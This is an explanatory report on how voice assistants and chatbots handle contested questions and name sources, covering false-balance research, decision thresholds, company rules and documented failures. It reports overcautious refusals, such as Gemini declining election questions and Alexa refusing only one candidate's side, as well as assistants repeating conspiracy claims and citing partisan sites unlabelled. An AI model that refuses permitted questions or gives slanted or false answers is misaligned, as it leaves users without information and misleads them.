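Philosophers of education distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only at understanding. A single spoken answer resembles directive teaching, while a reply that sets out several positions resembles non-directive teaching. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) reviews the tests philosophers have proposed for choosing between the two.

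Under the behavioural test, a question is contested if many people disagree about it. The test is easy to apply because pollsters can measure disagreement. Robert Dearden rejected it in 1981. He pointed out that children argue about capital cities and spellings that anyone can look up, and that treating every dispute as open encourages the idea that truth is whatever some group believes. Michael Hand, who developed Dearden's work, also thinks the test counts too many questions as contested. David Aldridge's *Reading Task*, a guide for students to one of Hand's articles, gives the example of people who deny that the world is round. The test also leaves out some questions that experts dispute. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, but the subject is too remote from most people's lives to cause a public dispute.

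Dearden and Hand prefer an epistemic test, which asks whether people can hold contrary views "without those views being contrary to reason". Hand claims that education should above all equip students to think and act rationally, so teachers should encourage them to accept a claim only if the evidence for it is good enough. A teacher should therefore endorse an answer when the evidence settles the question and stay neutral when it doesn't.

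Under the political test, a moral question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, do not settle it. Hand objects that this standard limits what a state may force people to do, whereas teaching is closer to giving advice. No government should make citizens eat vegetables, for example, but schools rightly recommend them. Anders and Shudak add that public values change. Western societies once treated divorce as plainly wrong, then argued about it, and now largely accept it. Abortion is another example. Their 2016 article lists it among Americans' constitutional rights, but the US Supreme Court ended that protection in 2022, although the moral arguments on each side had hardly changed.

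| Question | Do many people disagree? | Can informed people reasonably disagree? | Do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | No | Not a moral question |
| Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right? | Few outside physics | Yes | Not a moral question |
| Should people eat healthily? | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Should abortion be legal? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the country and the year |

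The epistemic test gives the most sensible results in this table, but somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. Hand applied it in 2007 to the question of whether homosexual acts are wrong. He examined three arguments that they are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. The difficulty, even for someone who agrees with him, is that people who accept one of the three arguments will think he settled the question by rejecting their premises. This kind of judgement affects more people when a company makes it for an assistant than when a teacher makes it for one class, because the company has customers in many countries.

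Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects Hand's two main arguments but keeps his test for "momentous" propositions, those on which a false belief has serious consequences. Warnick and Smith (2014) think the test overlooks how many dimensions a controversy can have, and argue for "soft-directive" teaching, which falls between endorsing one view and staying neutral. Defenders of the political test would limit what schools teach to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that this rule either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its supporters try to avoid them. Hand surveyed the objections to his test in *Revisited* (2026) and still defends it.

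Anders and Shudak propose that an issue is controversial when the authorities in the relevant fields cannot agree. This test is more practical for designers because they can survey expert opinion. It works for questions of fact but much less well for questions of value. A philosopher who has studied abortion for thirty years may know every argument, but has no authority to settle the matter for anyone else. An assistant should therefore apply the test of expert agreement to the factual part of a question and the test of reasonable disagreement to the part that depends on values.

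### How false balance misleads people

False balance means presenting a settled matter as if the evidence were evenly divided. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) opens with a case from 2018. BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate "Is climate change real?" with a man who denied it. About 97% of climate scientists at the time agreed that climate change was real. Read refused, and the station found someone else.

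Terzian argues that listeners who are left undecided by such a debate may be reasoning sensibly. Suppose you inherit an unsigned painting and two art historians disagree about whether a famous artist made it. If you know nothing about art and cannot tell which of them to trust, it makes sense to keep an open mind. Audiences do the same with a balanced report, treating the disagreement as evidence about the state of knowledge. On a specialised subject, it may be the only such evidence they have. The broadcaster is at fault for choosing one speaker from the 97% and one from the rest.

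Experiments support this account. Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues gave people newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Compared with people who read only the dominant view, those who read a balanced version thought experts were less certain and more divided. But the articles differed a good deal in content, and readers had no other information about what experts thought.

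Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, removed that second weakness by telling every participant how many experts were on each side. In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw one economic statement and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On a statement in favour of a carbon tax, 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. On a statement that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

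The two comments made people see less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists supported, even though the correct percentages were on the same screen. They made little difference on the other statements. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the widely supported statements to guide government policy.

Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews, where reading opposing excerpts made it harder for participants to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was small to medium (*d* from 0.29 to 0.59), and largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay more attention to it. Vaccines provoke stronger feelings than films or carbon taxes, so the size of the effect may differ for vaccines.

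Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, report three experiments on climate change in which reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus. This happened even when the consensus view was presented too, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Emphasising what most experts think led people to give the contrarians less weight. David Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that people use the consensus when someone reminds them of it.

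Such reminders are central to weight-of-evidence reporting, which the communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody described in 2005. A reporter may describe both views, but also tells the audience where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie. Wikipedia's editors follow a related rule. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), they try to reflect the relative number and significance of the sources on each side, and to describe a controversy without resolving it.

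This approach reduces the damage but may not remove it, since Koehler's participants had better information about the weight of opinion than any news report gives. In a study he cites, numbers worked better when they appeared with a photograph of scientists, which a loudspeaker can't provide. If a claim has almost no expert support, an assistant does better to leave out the case for it than to present it and add a disclaimer.

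A voice assistant also has to say aloud which side the evidence supports. In the 2019 British election, the Conservative Party claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. Terzian describes a 2023 study in which Hughes and colleagues found that the BBC set this claim against a rebuttal from the Labour leader on its main television news, but concluded on its website that the claim was wrong. A voice assistant could easily do the same by giving both sides aloud and showing the verdict in an app.

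### A sorting procedure

These tests and experiments suggest four steps:

1. **Split the question into facts and values.** "Is basic income good for society?" contains a factual question about how many hours people would work and a value question about whether income should depend on work.
2. **Check what the question takes for granted.** "Which vaccines cause autism?" assumes that some do. If an assumption is false, the answer should correct it before doing anything else.
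3. **Estimate how far experts agree on the factual part.** Systematic reviews, surveys of researchers and statements from several professional bodies are better evidence than the number of web pages on each side.
4. **Choose the form of the answer.**

| What the earlier steps show | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| The question is factual and experts agree | A direct answer |
| One answer has much more support, but a serious minority disagrees | An answer with a stated dispute |
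| Experts are divided, or the answer depends on values | Several positions |
| The user asks the assistant to make a personal political choice | Decline to choose, and offer information |

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a system for judging the neutrality of AI answers that sorts questions in a similar way. Its developers interviewed senior experts and built a flowchart that separates purely factual questions, requests to argue one side, loaded questions, "should" questions and open-ended ones, and applies a different standard to each. For example, the answer to a request for the best case against basic income should make that case, and the listener who asked for it already knows that it is one-sided. The developers acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about where the lines between these categories fall.

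Speech complicates the second step because people can convey an assumption through their tone. Ji and colleagues describe a sceptical user who asks whether climate change is *really* happening. A transcript loses the stress on that word. Even an assistant that detects it should be careful, since a worried person or a curious child could stress the same word. The safest course is to answer the question as worded, without guessing at the speaker's motives.

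### Vaccines, obesity, abortion and votes

"Do vaccines cause autism?" is a purely factual question. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and reported in 2019 that autism was no more common among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who had not. A voice assistant should answer with a direct no and a short reason.

The case also shows why the third step needs several sources. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page to state that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the change, which was not prompted by a new study. An assistant that relied only on this official site would have changed its answer overnight.

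The answer to "Is obesity a disease?" depends partly on how "disease" is defined, although the question looks factual. Doctors agree that obesity raises the risk of diabetes and heart disease, but they disagree about whether raising risk makes it a disease and whether the label helps patients get treatment or adds to stigma. The American Medical Association has classed obesity as a disease since 2013. In 2025 a commission of *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed calling it a disease only when excess fat already impairs organs or everyday activities. A voice assistant should therefore answer that major medical bodies treat obesity as a disease, but some experts would limit the term to people whose health it already affects.

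"Should abortion be legal?" has factual parts, such as what happens to women's health when a country bans it. But people who agree on those facts still disagree about the moral status of a fetus and a woman's right to decide what happens to her body. The answer needs to cover several positions, including that abortion should be legal only in some circumstances. The question also sounds much like "Is abortion legal?", which has a direct answer in any given place. If the speech recogniser may have confused the two, the assistant should check which question the user asked.

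"Whom should I vote for?" has no answer that holds for every listener, because it depends on what each voter wants. One-sided answers have also had some of their largest measured effects on this kind of question, at least when people know little about the candidates. The assistant should decline to choose, but it can say who is standing, compare what they propose on an issue the user names, and explain how to vote. The question of which candidate has promised to cut a particular tax is factual, even if the answer makes one candidate look better.

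### A threshold for uncertain cases

Often a designer, or the software, will not be sure whether a question is contested. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Let *C*1 be the cost of false balance, which arises when an assistant gives several positions on a settled question, and *C*2 the cost of a one-sided answer to a contested one. If the right choice costs nothing, the expected costs are:

- several positions: (1 − *p*) × *C*1
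- one answer: *p* × *C*2

Several positions are the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *C*1 is less than *p* × *C*2, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*1 / (*C*1 + *C*2)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. A design team can estimate it by asking how many needless second opinions it would accept to prevent one one-sided answer. If it would accept three, *C*2 is three times *C*1 and the threshold is 0.25. The costs in this table are invented to show the range:

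| Kind of question | *C*1 | *C*2 | Give several positions if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health claim that could lead parents to refuse a vaccine | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A dispute about a definition | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A policy question that turns on values | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

Tillson's point about momentous propositions applies here. False balance does more harm when false beliefs can injure people, so an assistant should have stronger grounds before it presents a second side to such a question.

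The formula compares only two kinds of answer, and an answer with a stated dispute is often better than either. Suppose *C*1 is 6 and *C*2 is 4, so the threshold is 0.6. Suppose also that an answer with a stated dispute has a cost of 1 if the question is settled, because it raises a little needless doubt, and 1.5 if the question is contested, because it says too little about the other side. It then has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 0.29 and 0.77. This kind of answer is a good default when designers are unsure, and it takes less time to say than a full account of each side.

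### Detecting contested questions automatically

People ask assistants too many questions for anyone to sort by hand, so software has to estimate *p*. Early systems learned from online votes. *Tartan* (2018), which describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, trained a classifier on four years of Reddit messages and the site's "controversiality" scores. Those scores depended partly on the forum, so praise for PlayStation could count as controversial among Nintendo fans.

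In *ControversialQA*, Wang, Zhu and Yang (2023) also used votes, to build a collection of nearly 10,000 questions, each with its best answer and its most controversial one. They found that controversy did not correlate strongly with sentiment, so a filter for angry or offensive language will miss many disputes. Retrieval-based question-answering systems could not distinguish the controversial answers from the acceptable ones.

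Newer methods use language models. *DELPHI* (2023) used a model to give controversy scores to hundreds of thousands of questions from the website Quora, and then had people review a sample with many questions likely to be disputed. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) defines "no-consensus" questions as those with several valid answers on which human annotators are likely to disagree. Its examples range from public policy debates to whether someone is in the wrong for not liking a Valentine's gift.

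Votes and annotators' disagreements mostly measure whether people disagree, so they have the same faults as the behavioural test. A classifier trained on them may flag questions about vaccines and miss questions about quantum mechanics. The filter in *FINEST* (2026), a project on sensitive topics in Korean, has a different weakness. It uses a language model instructed to treat a question as non-controversial if it seeks information rather than opinion. Under that rule, the question of whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment would count as non-controversial, although Koehler's panel of economists split almost evenly on it.

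Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms, because most questions are not contested (over 90% in *DELPHI*). Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are contested, and a classifier is right about 90% of contested questions and 90% of uncontested ones. It will flag 45 contested questions and 95 uncontested ones, so only 32% of the flagged questions are contested. Given the table above, 32% is high enough to justify presenting several positions on a policy question but far too low for a health claim. A flag should therefore lead to a closer check of the evidence before the assistant decides whether to give a two-sided answer.

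### What users expect and approve of

For *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues*, Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken (2025) surveyed 803 regular users of voice assistants in Germany in August and September 2022. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how important various qualities were when an assistant answers questions about climate change, the coronavirus pandemic or politics.

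| Expectation | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Neutral information, with context and analysis | 5.3 |
| Naming its sources | 5.3 |
| Practical advice and support | 5.3 |
| Stating what is unknown or uncertain | 5.2 |
| Conversation and dialogue | 4.4 |

Greussing and colleagues conclude that people expect from assistants much what they expect from journalists. They took their survey items from research on journalism but did not ask the same people to rate journalists, so the comparison is indirect. People also tend to rate most good things as important when asked about them one at a time. The lower score for dialogue is more informative, because it suggests users would not accept a friendly manner as a substitute for neutrality.

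One group, about a third of the users, often asked assistants for help with complex matters, such as the pros and cons of electric cars. This group was also the most inclined to see the assistant as a person and expected the most from it. Its members wanted both neutrality and advice. An assistant can easily provide both when the question is about electric cars, but not when it is about how to vote.

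Expecting neutrality in general is different from liking a balanced answer to a question you care about. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* with 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, including abortion, gun control and universal basic income. Participants stated their position and then rated written AI answers. The balanced answers gave one short paragraph to each side and ended with a sentence acknowledging the tradeoffs.

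| Written answer | Approval from the conservative side (0 to 1) | Approval from the liberal side (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, people approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their side, but on abortion, conservatives approved of the balanced answer 26% less. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to people who object to hearing the other side at all. In response to a balanced answer on school vouchers, one participant wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin".

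This is encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to give several positions on questions of value. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose such questions, and approval would be a poor guide to answering a factual one. If half the public believed that vaccines cause autism, an answer that both halves liked equally could still be false balance. Participants also read the answers rather than hearing them, and two paragraphs take much longer to hear than a typical spoken reply.

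### Company rules on contested topics

AI companies have written rules on political subjects, partly under pressure. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document of rules for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists rules to assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and treat no topic as off limits, apart from a set of safety rules. In pilot studies by OpenAI, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

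Anthropic comes close to adopting the epistemic test. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has trained into its Claude models since early 2024, including avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". This leaves the model to judge what is reasonable. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, also tells it to use neutral terms, keep unsolicited political opinions to itself and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which requires describing a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own. Since January 2026, Anthropic has described a longer document, Claude's constitution, as the final authority on its intentions for the model.

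Google says in its overview of the Gemini app that Gemini is designed to offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for one. In September 2024, videos showed Amazon's Alexa giving reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declining to give any for Donald Trump. Amazon called this an error and said it had fixed it.

The only rule described here that mentions speech is one in OpenAI's list requiring a model to keep to the preset voice, which concerns how it sounds. A rule about presenting perspectives is easy to satisfy in a six-paragraph written answer, but it gives little guidance to a designer who has fifteen seconds of speech and must decide which perspectives to leave out.

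It can also be unclear whose rules apply. Amazon's Alexa+ uses Anthropic's models for some tasks, and a company that builds on another's model usually writes its own system prompt. The new product may keep traits from the model's training, but it doesn't necessarily use the instructions Anthropic writes for its own apps.

### When to decline

Declining to answer has drawbacks for users, though it can look like the safest choice for a company because a refusal has no slant that anyone can quote. A driver or a blind person who asks about abortion and hears "I can't help with that" may have no easy way to look further. If the question contained a false assumption, the refusal does not correct it. In 2024 Google's Gemini app began to decline many questions about elections and political figures and to suggest Google Search instead, which is of little help to someone who has only a speaker and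 no screen.

Uneven refusals are worse. Alexa's answers about Harris and Trump favoured one side even though the reply about Trump contained no political claim. Refusing to discuss a settled question can also mislead. If an assistant won't discuss vaccines and autism, a listener may conclude that there is something to hide.

Stray and colleagues point out that refusing to answer may show no slant and still satisfy nobody, although they did not test refusals. Some of their participants praised one-sided answers for engaging with a controversial topic instead of avoiding it.

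The threshold model gives a rough idea of when the assistant should decline to answer. In the example where *C*1 is 6 and *C*2 is 4, the best of the three kinds of answer never has an expected loss above about 1.4. If a refusal carries the same loss whether or not the question is contested, it makes sense only when that loss is below about 1.4, which is roughly a third of the loss from a one-sided answer. Few questions will meet this condition if the assistant can give a decent short answer. The condition is easier to meet when the assistant has no reliable information, as may happen with a local election or an event that is still unfolding.

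An assistant usually needs to decline only part of a request. For example, it can refuse to pick a candidate but offer to compare the candidates on housing or tax.

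## Choosing a source and naming it aloud

A spoken answer of one or two sentences usually has room for only one source. Software picks that source from whatever it can search or has a licence to use, and nobody at the company compares the options for each question. The choice can depend on factors that have little to do with the source's reliability.

### How one source fills the only slot

One way a source gets chosen is by ranking high in ordinary search results. Search Engine Land's *Google's “One True Answer” problem*, published in March 2017, describes how the Google Home speaker read out featured snippets, which Google takes from those results. Google was then handling more than five billion queries a day and showing a snippet for roughly 750 million of them, far too many for people to check.

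A high search ranking gets a page considered, but a close match with the wording of the question can decide which passage the assistant reads aloud. When VentureBeat tested Alexa in 2019, it answered "What wine goes with chili?" with "Red wine". When the question was "What wine goes well with chili?", Alexa gave two sentences on Pinot Noir and Beaujolais. It also answered a question about why cows are bad for the environment, but had no answer when asked whether they are.

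Matching words is also different from checking what a page claims. In 2014, Google's answer box named Barack Obama as King of the United States. Search Engine Land reported the mistake, and Google then used that report as its source for the same claim.

Rare questions make poor matches more likely. Many good pages explain how long to boil an egg, but newspapers seldom write about nonexistent coup plots, so the few pages that mention one may come from people who believe it is real. Search researchers call such a gap a data void. An assistant can respond by staying silent or by searching more widely. In 2017, Google Home could tell users whether guinea pigs can eat grapes. Its rivals relied more on databases and vetted sources, which, according to Search Engine Land, gave them fewer bad answers but also fewer useful ones.

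Amazon asked its customers to answer questions that Alexa could not. The programme, Alexa Answers, began in 2018, and Amazon said a month of internal testing had produced more than 100,000 responses, which Alexa had given to customers millions of times. Contributors typed answers of up to 300 characters, The Columbian reported. They saw a question only after enough people had asked Alexa without getting an answer, so the programme specialised in subjects that better sources had missed. Ratings from listeners and other contributors helped decide which answers Alexa used.

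Listeners can't easily rate such answers, because most people who ask a question don't know the answer. VentureBeat found a contributor's claim that orange is the hottest colour of flame, and advice on solving a Rubik's cube that promoted a Lego robotics kit. Amazon has since closed the programme, citing improvements to its AI systems.

Contracts also shape what an assistant can use. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Alexa used outlets such as Reuters, the Associated Press and The Wall Street Journal to answer news questions, and that Amazon was seeking licences for the next version of Alexa. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) describes one resulting deal, which lets Alexa use summaries and short excerpts from The New York Times. The newspaper was then suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, so the sources a listener hears can depend on a publisher's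 deals and disputes with the company behind the assistant.

Apple announced its own partnerships with news publishers on 30 November 2026. The company says the aim is to make answers "more timely and accurate" (Scire, 2026, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*). The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that publishers will share a pool of money according to how much Apple uses their work. This gives them a reason to write articles that software can easily turn into an answer, which may not be the articles that best explain a dispute.

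Licences still have a clear advantage, because a company that signs a contract knows whom it is dealing with. Licensing can also reduce the shortage of pages on local subjects. Amazon's licences cover more than 200 local newspapers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Alexa feature generates entire podcast episodes using AI*. But a licensed newspaper publishes opinion columns as well as reporting, and a list of respectable outlets does not guarantee a range of views.

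Finally, outsiders can write pages that these systems are likely to pick up. In 2017, Search Engine Land judged that most bad snippets came from Google's poor selections, not from manipulation. That is harder to assume now. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up a group of sites of unknown origin before the November midterm elections, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

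Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises a test by the American broadcaster NPR. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Its code labelled them as news articles, a label that software can read but visitors normally never see. ChatGPT cited the Beacon's network of sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, so it is not certain that their operators had chatbots in mind.

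### Four documented failures

Journalists and fact-checkers found the best-known failures by questioning the assistants. These cases show how an assistant can end up using a bad source, but not how often it happens.

In March 2017, a BBC journalist asked a Google Home speaker whether Obama was planning a coup. The speaker replied that he might be in bed with the Communist Chinese and planning a coup at the end of his term, the BBC's *Google's fake news Snippets* recounts, although Obama had already left office. The answer came from a featured snippet about a video by the Western Center for Journalism. Anyone who typed the question saw the same snippet, but the first link below it led to an article debunking the claim. The speaker didn't mention that article, which made the spoken mistake worse than the written one. When asked the same question, Alexa said it could not find the answer, according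 to Android Authority.

The chemtrails case shows how a question's wording and thin coverage of a topic can combine to produce a false answer. Believers in this conspiracy theory think the white trails behind aircraft come from a secret spraying programme. *Chemtrails are not real, no matter what Alexa says* (Curet, 2022) traces the problem to 2018, when news stories reported that Alexa had defined chemtrails as chemical or biological agents from clandestine government programmes. In 2022 a woman on TikTok asked Alexa about "the purpose of spraying chemtrails", and it replied that the main purpose was to reduce the human population. When Curet asked the same question, Alexa's answer mentioned weather control and tests on people.

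That question assumes that the spraying happens, as does "What are they spraying in our skies?", which led Alexa to repeat the theory again in January 2024. A page by an atmospheric chemist matches neither question well, because the chemist denies there is any purpose to explain. Curet found a match on Alexa Answers, where a customer had listed sterilisation and mind control among the supposed motives, but it is unclear where Alexa's own replies came from. None of the replies Curet quotes names a source.

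A video of a smart speaker is weak evidence by itself, because customers can program Alexa to say set phrases. But Curet's own test supports the videos, and Amazon confirmed to Lead Stories (2024) that the January 2024 recording was authentic.

Alexa named its sources in the third case. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (October 2023) reported that Alexa had blamed "a massive amount of election fraud", citing the video site Rumble. Alexa cited the newsletter service Substack in another answer, and in a third it said that Donald Trump had won Pennsylvania, citing "an Alexa answers contributor". Almost anyone can publish on Rumble or Substack, so a listener who hears only the platform's name can't tell who made the claim.

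Alexa had better sources available. It correctly answered "Who won the 2020 election?" with a result from Reuters. When the Post asked whether the results were fraudulent, Alexa cited CNN and said there was no evidence of widespread fraud. Meredith Broussard of New York University suggested to the Post that developers may have been alternating between sources from the left and the right to try to be balanced. If so, this was false balance across answers, because each listener heard only the side their wording brought up. Amazon did not explain the choice of sources. Its spokeswoman said that Alexa names its sources "during elections", but people argue about past elections year-round, and the Post ran its tests more than a year before the next presidential vote.

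The last case most clearly shows that naming a good source may not be enough. In October 2024 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2024) reported that Alexa was reading out false claims in its name. When a reader asked whether the recent Northern Lights were natural, Alexa replied "From fullfact.org" and said that a research facility in Alaska had generated them. Full Fact had published the claim to refute it. In the same way, Alexa told the charity's staff that members of parliament could claim £50 for breakfast.

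Full Fact's articles open with one box for the claim and another for the verdict, tagged so that software can tell them apart. The charity suspects that Alexa read the claim and skipped the verdict. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes further tests in which Alexa did much the same with articles by the Australian Associated Press and by VERA Files in the Philippines. The organisations were real, reliable and relevant, but Alexa told listeners the opposite of what they had concluded. Amazon said its systems had pulled the responses out of context.

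| Failure | First fix | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home on a coup | Google removed the snippet and apologised | In 2022 Google began checking whether several good sources agree with a snippet |
| Alexa on chemtrails | Amazon corrected the 2018 answer | The theory came back under other wordings in 2022 and 2024, and Amazon blocked or changed those answers too |
| Alexa on the 2020 election | Alexa declined the questions the Post had flagged | Other questions still produced claims of fraud |
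| Alexa and fact-checkers | Alexa stopped giving the false answers Full Fact had listed | About a week later, new questions produced false claims in other fact-checkers' names |

Each first fix dealt with particular answers but not the method that had produced them, so rewording the question could bring the problem back. Declining to answer the election questions was also a poor fix, because Alexa already had an accurate answer from CNN. For the fact-checks, a more general fix would make the software read the verdict whenever it reads the claim.

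Companies also hear about bad answers less often than they might expect. Google relies partly on users' reports to find bad snippets, but its help page directs people to a feedback link below the snippet, which someone listening to a speaker can't see. A deeper problem, according to Search Engine Land, is that people who ask whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to be told that he is, and people who would object to that answer rarely ask the question.

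Today's language models can weigh several documents before answering, which should prevent some of these mistakes. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though their test was stricter. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page were false. But the chatbots' answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search results did, so a model can get better at rejecting false claims without getting better at choosing sources. In another study, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets in 35% of their answers on foreign policy.

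### What each form of attribution costs

An assistant can attribute an answer in several ways. The times below assume 150 words a minute, a normal speaking pace.

| Form | Example | Extra words | Extra time | What the listener gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | n/a | 0 | None | Nothing |
| Vague formula | "According to recent media reports" | 5 | 2 seconds | A hint that somebody published it |
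| Named outlet | "According to Reuters" | 3 | About 1 second | A way to judge the answer, if they know the outlet |
| Named outlet and its stake | "According to the Sugar Association, which represents sugar producers" | 9 | About 4 seconds | A way to judge an outlet they have never heard of |
| Link on a screen or in a history | "I've saved the link in your app" | 0 to 7 | Up to 3 seconds | A way to check later |

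"According to recent media reports" takes longer to say than "According to Reuters", and nobody can check it. It could describe a wire service or a website that someone set up last month. An assistant that can truthfully say it has found at least one report, and might as well name that report.

Alexa's old label for crowd-sourced answers, "According to an Amazon customer", was as short as the vague formula but much more informative. Listeners could tell that the answer came from a member of the public, but not whether that person had been right before. VentureBeat also found that the Alexa app in Canada was leaving the label out, which listeners had no way of knowing. Amazon fixed the bug about a week after hearing of it.

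Search Engine Land proposed a different kind of label, in which Google would begin with "Here's our best guess" or admit that it was not sure the answer was correct. This adds four to eight words. It would have suited the coup answer, but if an assistant says it before every reply, people will soon stop noticing it. It also describes only the assistant's confidence, not the source's interests, so listeners would not learn from it that a confident answer came from a campaign group.

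A link takes little or no speaking time and leaves a record. Siri AI's answers will include links users can tap, according to CNA's *Apple taps news publishers to power responses from Siri AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Conde Nast And Other Publishers To Leverage Amazon's New Alexa+* reports that Alexa+ can link its summaries of Condé Nast's magazines to the originals.

A saved link should lead to the article behind the answer and include the date on which the assistant used it. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) reports that on the day of Apple's announcement, Nieman Lab asked Siri AI what was happening in Boston and got links to the homepages of three local newsrooms. A request for national news produced a different kind of link. This was one quick check, but it shows a weakness. A homepage changes through the day, so by evening it may no longer mention the article behind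 a morning answer.

For people who can't look at a screen, an assistant could leave the source out of its first reply and give it when someone asks, "Who says so?" This doesn't burden people who don't care about the source, but it only helps those who think to ask. On contested questions, the assistant should name the source in its first reply, because the source may explain the answer's slant.

### What listeners do with a spoken source

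People seem to notice a source when they hear one. In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, listeners rated answers lower when the assistant named a less credible source, but not when it named no source. A company that wants its assistant to sound believable therefore has little reason to name a weak source.

Some of the people Wardle and colleagues interviewed also objected to Alexa's sources, but they could read the sources' names on a screen. Someone listening over a kitchen fan may not hear the names clearly.

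Neither study settles whether people remember the source. A listener may repeat a claim about basic income after forgetting that it came from a campaign group. The only evidence on whether people follow up a source is indirect and comes from screens, where people seldom click the links in an AI summary. Following up a spoken name takes more effort than clicking, so few listeners are likely to do it. The name should therefore help people judge the answer as they hear it.

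### When a name is not enough

Naming a source aloud helps only listeners who know what the source is. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit in Politico of seven chatbots. The audit used election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

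The percentages correspond to whole answers. If each chatbot gave 24, the results were:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 | 48.2% |

The gap between Claude and Gemini is only two answers, which means little when each chatbot gave so few. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to attribute to chance. The missing labels are the more striking result, because they hardly depend on which chatbot someone used. In 80 of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, the chatbot gave the link without saying that the site was partisan, which is what a voter most needed to know about it.

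Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period, which gave the chatbots more pages to find, so the gap need not mean that the chatbots favoured the left.

The audit has limits. NewsGuard chose prompts that involved these sites, so the 48.2% does not estimate how often chatbots cite partisan sites in election answers generally. NewsGuard also sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it has an interest in finding that chatbots need such labels. The audit tested what chatbots cited but did not measure whether anyone believed the answers.

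Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs The Alaska Navigator. A real local paper, the Juneau Independent, identified both publishers and had to explain that it was unrelated to The Alaska Independent. On a screen, a suspicious reader can open the site and look for an owner. Someone who hears "According to The Alaska Independent" will probably picture a local newsroom, so naming this source aloud may mislead listeners more than leaving it out.

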